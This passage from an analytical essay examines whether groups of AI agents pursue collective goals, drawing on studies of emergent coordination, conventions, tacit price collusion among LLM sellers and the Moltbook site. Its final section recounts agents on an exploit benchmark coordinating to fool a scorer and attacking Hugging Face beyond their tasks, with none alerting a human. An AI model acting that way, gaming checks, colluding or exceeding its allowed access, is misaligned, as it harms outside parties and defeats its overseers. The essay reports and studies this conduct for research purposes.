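These methods require an assessor to propose a goal and work out how the network would behave if it had that goal. Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) looks for signs that a group is more than a collection of individuals, without first proposing a goal for it.

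Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't talk, see one another's guesses or find out how many of them there were. If the target is 43, the total is too low when all ten agents guess 4 and too high when they all guess 5. To win, they have to guess different numbers, for example seven guessing 4 and three guessing 5.

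Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the rules and some advice on strategy. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

His main measure uses mutual information. He takes two agents' current guesses, *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ, and divides what they reveal about the pair's next guesses, *T*, into four parts:

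I(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ; *T*) = *U*ᵢ + *U*ⱼ + redundancy + synergy

*U*ᵢ is the information that only agent *i*'s guess provides, and *U*ⱼ is the information that only agent *j*'s guess provides. Redundancy is the information either guess provides by itself, and synergy is the information only the combination provides. For example, suppose high and low guesses are equally common, and both agents guess high next time if their current guesses differ and low if they match. Neither guess alone helps predict the next round, but the two together determine it, so all of the information is synergy.

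Small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl shuffled each group's data many times and counted the synergy as significant only if it was unusually high compared with the shuffled versions.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups with significant synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses help predict the group's next error | no | no | yes |

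In all three conditions, more groups passed the synergy test than the 5% or so expected by luck, so all three clearly had some structure. But the condition with the fewest synergistic groups was the only one in which the agents' guesses carried reliable information about how far the group would be from its target. Agents in that condition also settled into more distinct roles. The three prompts had no significant effect on how often groups won.

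These results depend partly on how the data are analysed. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the behaviour of simple agents that only follow the feedback, only the third condition showed significant synergy. Another of his tests compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with the sum of how well each agent's guess predicts it. Only 3.5% of groups passed individually, fewer than chance would produce, although the evidence from all groups combined was highly significant.

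Synergy isn't a goal, however. A group's guesses can be tightly linked yet swing endlessly between too high and too low, never getting closer to the target. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though groups with both did better. He describes synergy as a structural property that also occurs in very simple systems.

Measuring synergy could also lead an assessor to overlook a network that behaves like a single agent. A thousand copies of one model, all doing the same thing for the same owner, would have high redundancy and little synergy, yet they might be very easy to predict as a single agent. Riedl also knew what his groups were supposed to achieve, so he could measure their distance from it. Nobody could do that for a network whose goal is unknown. His method may be more useful for finding which agents in a large network are unusually closely linked,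 so that an assessor knows where to experiment.

### Measuring how strongly an agent pursues a goal

Researchers have developed several ways to measure goal-directedness in single agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a score:

score = average log probability of the agent's actual choices, as predicted from the goal − log(1/*n*)

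Here *n* is the number of available actions, so log(1/*n*) is the score of a random guess. Predicting behaviour from a goal means assuming that the agent achieves the goal to some degree, whichever fits its behaviour best, and is otherwise as random as possible. If a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the prediction scores −0.50 and a random guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for two options.

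An agent that doesn't care about the outcome has no reason to favour any action, so assuming indifference predicts no better than chance and scores zero. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such scores a negative sign.

An assessor could apply the same score to a group by treating all its members' choices as one decision. But ten agents with two options each have 1,024 possible combinations of choices, and a hundred agents have more than 10³⁰. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out a further difficulty when agents react to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best strategy depends on the other's, so the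 calculations quickly become unmanageable.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how anyone could distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a slightly more specific one, such as winning it by a wide margin. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. This is less damaging to the behavioural approach than it sounds, because Jørgensen and colleagues claim little more than a good fit. An experiment can often distinguish two goals that predict different behaviour, and there is no need to distinguish them if their predictions match in every situation anyone cares about.

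Failure is another problem, since an agent may pursue a goal wholeheartedly but lack the skill to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's result with the best its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

One study asked language models to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. It tested skills such as measuring and planning separately, then calculated how well each model should do if it used those skills fully. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of that level, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. The method still applies, although those models are now old.

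The difficult part of assessing a network is deciding what it is able to do. Suppose the Lisbon agents make a total profit of 2,400 tokens a month. They would make 400 if they acted at random and 2,900 if they bought the subscription and served the hundred charities. Their score for maximising total profit is their gain over acting at random divided by the largest gain possible, which is 2,000/2,500, or 0.8. But if the owners are unable to agree on how to share the cost, 2,400 is the best they can do, and the score is 1. The assessor has to decide whether a failure to cooperate is a missing skill or a sign that there is no common goal.

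Looking inside an agent can help explain its mistakes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids with walls. From the model's internal activity, they reconstructed a rough map of where it represented itself and the goal. On average, about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. Some of those moves would have fitted the map by chance, because on an open grid two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. They also couldn't reliably change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity in one layer at a time, so the map's role in its decisions remains uncertain.

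Behaviour alone could also mislead in these grids. When Arghal and colleagues included a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer might have inferred that collecting keys was one of the model's goals. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

A network's information is spread across messages, databases, prices and the private memories of its agents, so there is no single set of internal activity to examine. Many of the agents' owners also can't inspect the internals of the models they use.

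Another approach is to test whether a system keeps pursuing a goal under pressure. *Defining AI Agents* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which measures, among other things, how well a system keeps to its purpose when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it. An assessor could try this on a network by sending it misleading jobs. But an agent that declined one might be following its owner's instructions, so the assessor would also need to check whether the rest of the network worked around the disruption.

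### What an assessor could do with a live network

Someone assessing the Lisbon network should compare several explanations, including that it has no collective goal and its four agents each seek their own profit. The next table shows what three explanations predict. B's owner doesn't subscribe at the original price of 300 tokens a month, because the owner would collect only 200 from the extra jobs.

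| Change | The network maximises total profit | The network summarises free papers as cheaply as D allows | Four agents each seek their own profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D starts checking for side effects | Summaries include them | Summaries include them | Summaries include them |
| The assessor pays for the subscription | No change, because the network would already have bought it | The hundred charities get summaries | The hundred charities get summaries |
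| The subscription falls to 150 tokens | No change, for the same reason | The charities still get nothing | B's owner subscribes, and the charities get summaries |

Changing D's checks would not help choose between these explanations, because all three correctly predict the result. Paying for the subscription would rule out total profit as the goal if the network then began serving the charities. Only the cheaper subscription can distinguish a collective goal of summarising free papers from four separate goals. If B's owner subscribes at 150 tokens, the assessor should abandon or revise the hypothesis that the network has that collective goal.

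An accurate model of all four agents will always predict at least as well as a model with a single agent. But an outsider may be able to test the simpler model without knowing the owners' costs and instructions.

On a network that uses a public blockchain, the assessor could see payments, stakes and changes to the rules, and also validators' scores if they aren't encrypted. Private messages, prompts and the agents' internal workings would stay hidden unless the owners shared them. The assessor might not know which agents have the same owner, and so might be unable to tell whether ten agents that always act together belong to ten businesses that have come to share a goal or to one business with ten accounts.

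The assessor could also change some things without anyone's permission, since anybody can submit jobs, offer higher prices or run an agent. The assessor could measure the effect of a detail in a request, such as a bonus for listing side effects, fairly well by sending similar requests with and without it. Changing the payment rule would be more informative, but that requires a vote or the cooperation of whoever controls the software. When the rule changes for other reasons, the assessor can compare behaviour before and after, though token prices and the agents' models may have changed at the same time.

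Other experiments aren't possible on a live network. The assessor can't replay last month without B to see what would have happened. It would also be reckless to threaten to shut down a network that hospitals depend on just to see how it responds. A copy would be safer to test, but it would lack the private agents and the real money, and its agents might behave differently if they recognised that they were being tested.

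Arghal and colleagues list the conditions under which behavioural experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The agent must see its whole situation, maximise its utility perfectly and keep the same goal in every new environment, and the experimenter must be able to design those environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold even for a single language-model agent. Someone assessing a network should therefore expect to rule out some goals and find that others predict its behaviour well under the conditions tested.

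Even that finding may not last. Jørgensen and colleagues' models describe systems that have reached equilibrium, and don't cover how agents learn or keep cycling through strategies in response to one another. Owners on an open network keep replacing their agents, so the assessor would have to repeat the experiments whenever enough of the agents had changed.

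## What large groups of AI agents have been seen to pursue

Few researchers have run experiments like these on large groups of agents, but several have recorded what such groups do. Some groups reached agreements nobody had asked for, and one attacked a company unrelated to its members' tasks. In each case, the group may have had a goal its members lacked, or the members' own goals and shared training may explain what it did.

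### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

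In populations of 24, all the agents ended up using the same letter. This took at most about 15 rounds with three of the four models, and longer with Llama 2, the oldest. Populations of 200 reached agreement about as quickly.

Each agent scored points only by matching its current partner, so none was trying to bring about general agreement. The result doesn't require a collective goal, because a much simpler mathematical model, in which agents remember past games and guess what their next partner will say, predicts nearly the same course of events.

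The choice of letter is harder to explain. When the only options were Q and M, new agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which could be chance. By their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, and their populations settled on M much more often than on Q. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that can arise even when individual agents are unbiased.

The individual agents did have a bias, but it appeared only after certain experiences. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing a new agent would therefore miss the bias, though testing it with many different histories could reveal it. The population's preference for M came from its members, even though none of them showed it at the start.

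Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, about 25% of the group had to be committed to the change. Among language models, the share needed ranged from 2%, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents. On an open network, one owner might be able to change a convention by registering a few copies of an agent that always uses the alternative, but it would be hard to predict how many were needed.

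Each of these populations consisted of copies of one model, and different models favoured different letters, so the results are weak evidence about a network like the one in Lisbon. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites a study by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) similarly think that groups of language models base their norms on what they learned in training. Models can also get an aim from training when people don't give them one. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 copies of GPT-4o near a simulated bar without giving them a task, and most of them went in.

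### Keeping prices high

Sellers can keep prices high without ever agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion. In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple learning programs can do this. Their programs set prices over and over again, couldn't communicate, and learned by trial and error which prices paid best. The economists measured the result as

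Δ = (π − π꜀) / (πₘ − π꜀)

where π is the sellers' average profit, π꜀ is their profit under ordinary competition, and πₘ is their profit if a single owner set all the prices. With two sellers, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. If two translation agents would each earn 100 tokens a month by competing and 150 under a single owner, a Δ of 0.8 means that each earns 140.

When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. The programs had therefore learned to punish undercutting, although nobody had designed them to.

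These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, but language models need far fewer. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found this in 2024 when they asked pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit. The agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. Small changes in the prompt affected prices, which were lower when it reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales.

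More recent results are mixed. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' 2026 experiment, half of the runs without rules ended in severe collusion, but Struski and colleagues' traders reached poor prices partly because they bargained badly.

A colluding pair behaves somewhat like one firm that maximises joint profit, although neither seller is trying to do that. Each seller's own goal may explain its behaviour just as well, because a seller that expects retaliation has a selfish reason not to cut its price. Changing one seller's costs could help separate the two explanations. Suppose C can translate a page for 1 token and an equally good rival needs 3. A firm that owned both would give C all the work. If C and its rival kept sharing the customers, it would be wrong to describe the pair as pursuing joint profit.

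Most of these experiments also paired sellers that ran on the same model or learned in the same way. Sellers with different models might find it harder to settle on a high price, or one might learn to exploit the other.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and started inventing a private language. If thousands of agents with different owners had done this on their own, it would be strong evidence that an open network can form its own goals.

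In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this came from people. Security researchers had discovered that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and others found that people could post as any agent. The agents' software normally woke them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so Li measured how much the gaps between each account's posts varied, dividing their standard deviation by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li took a value below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was acting by itself, and a value above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it.

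Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li traced six themes that had spread widely, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments, apparently as part of one coordinated operation, until the site intervened.

But timing is an indirect measure. An agent might post irregularly because its software reacts to events, and an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals might be posting what its owner wrote. Li also looked for promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts, but the results didn't match those from timing. Li concludes that the two methods detect different kinds of influence. That may be right, but then the second method doesn't confirm the first.

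A shutdown of the site provided better evidence. When it reopened after 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were ones with irregular timing. This suggests that those accounts had attentive owners, though it doesn't prove that the owners decided what the agents wrote.

The agents' conversations were also shallow. Almost 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and agents rarely engaged with those that had engaged with them.

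*Form Without Function* (2026) used changes in Moltbook's instructions to separate their effects from those of the underlying models. The amount of posting, commenting, voting and spam changed with the instructions. Strict limits altered behaviour overnight, while agents mostly ignored advice. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, so the paper attributes these to the models. Someone who knew the site's rules and the models' tendencies could therefore predict much of what happened on Moltbook without assuming that the site had a goal.

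Other researchers found more social behaviour. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the customs of particular communities, and objected when others broke them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns seen in human communities. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Form Without Function* that votes carried little information and agents rarely argued. Even if *MoltNet* is right, agents that each respond to upvotes and follow local customs needn't share a goal. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the site was a thin imitation of human conversation or a kind of social life that doesn't look much like ours.

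Moltbook's agents had far more owners than those in the laboratory experiments, which makes Moltbook more relevant to open networks. But the similar tone and vocabulary of its agents suggest that they shared much of their training, so having thousands of owners probably added less variety than one might expect.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest example of a large group of agents pursuing a goal comes from inside one company, OpenAI. In July 2026, it launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using a particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but one with an impossible task found a place where others could read its messages, and asked for ideas. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and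 files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. The agents were looking for a way to get passing marks on impossible tasks. They worked out the answers within hours but didn't think they could use them, because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got them. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI hadn't included it, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

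They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing each agent several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
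| Exploring whatever might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, for much of their analysis. They warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

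### How the aim spread

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the second agent began assigning work to hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents it chose often passed parts of their work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received jobs that traced back to the second agent.

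This agent didn't lead the attack, however. The agent that had started the board was the first to suggest looking for access to Hugging Face, because it thought a restricted dataset there might help. Another agent took up the search and posted what it found. Once a third agent had confirmed that an attack could work, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. Many recognised that this was outside their task, but one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

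The mistaken belief about the scorer spread in the same way. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the agents to people who pass on rumours in a disaster. Agents repeated the claim and confirmed it for one another, but they had all got it from the same paper or from each other, so their agreement added no evidence. Some agents later began signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation, which could establish who had made a claim but not whether it was true.

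### Whether the attackers had a collective goal

Most of what the group did is easy to explain without a collective goal. Nearly every agent wanted to understand the scorer and could expect to benefit if the group succeeded.

It is harder to explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The agents running these experiments looked for volunteers with little time left, and sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer promised to take part, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but seems to have gone ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise. Several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose. But the agent that first proposed one such experiment removed its own version of it minutes before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task was too great.

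The group was also less unified than a single agent would have been. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead. At other times they deferred to one another. An agent that wanted to email a researcher to request access to data asked the board first, and dropped the plan when another agent objected.

A useful experiment would be to tell a similar group the truth about the scorer. If the agents wanted only passing marks, they should submit their answers and lose interest in Hugging Face. If they carried on, that would suggest they had come to value the group's access and abilities for some other reason. METR couldn't test the main model this way because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.

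That model, which OpenAI had built for research and never released, ran about 95% of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol ran most or all of the others. The investigators suggest that newcomers may have immediately understood very terse messages because the agents were so similar. In an earlier incident that began in May 2026, agents made about 17,000 edits to a disused programming wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Those agents were also OpenAI's, so the incident isn't independent evidence. Simon notes that when agents independently invent the same way to communicate, their shared training may be the reason.

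The reason these agents helped one another matters for open networks. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) suggests that training may have led them to value the success of whatever group they are in, or to act as if they benefit when similar agents succeed. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. If they value any group they join, agents from different companies might make similar sacrifices for one another. But if they favour agents like themselves, C would have little reason to risk its job for B unless the two ran on similar models.
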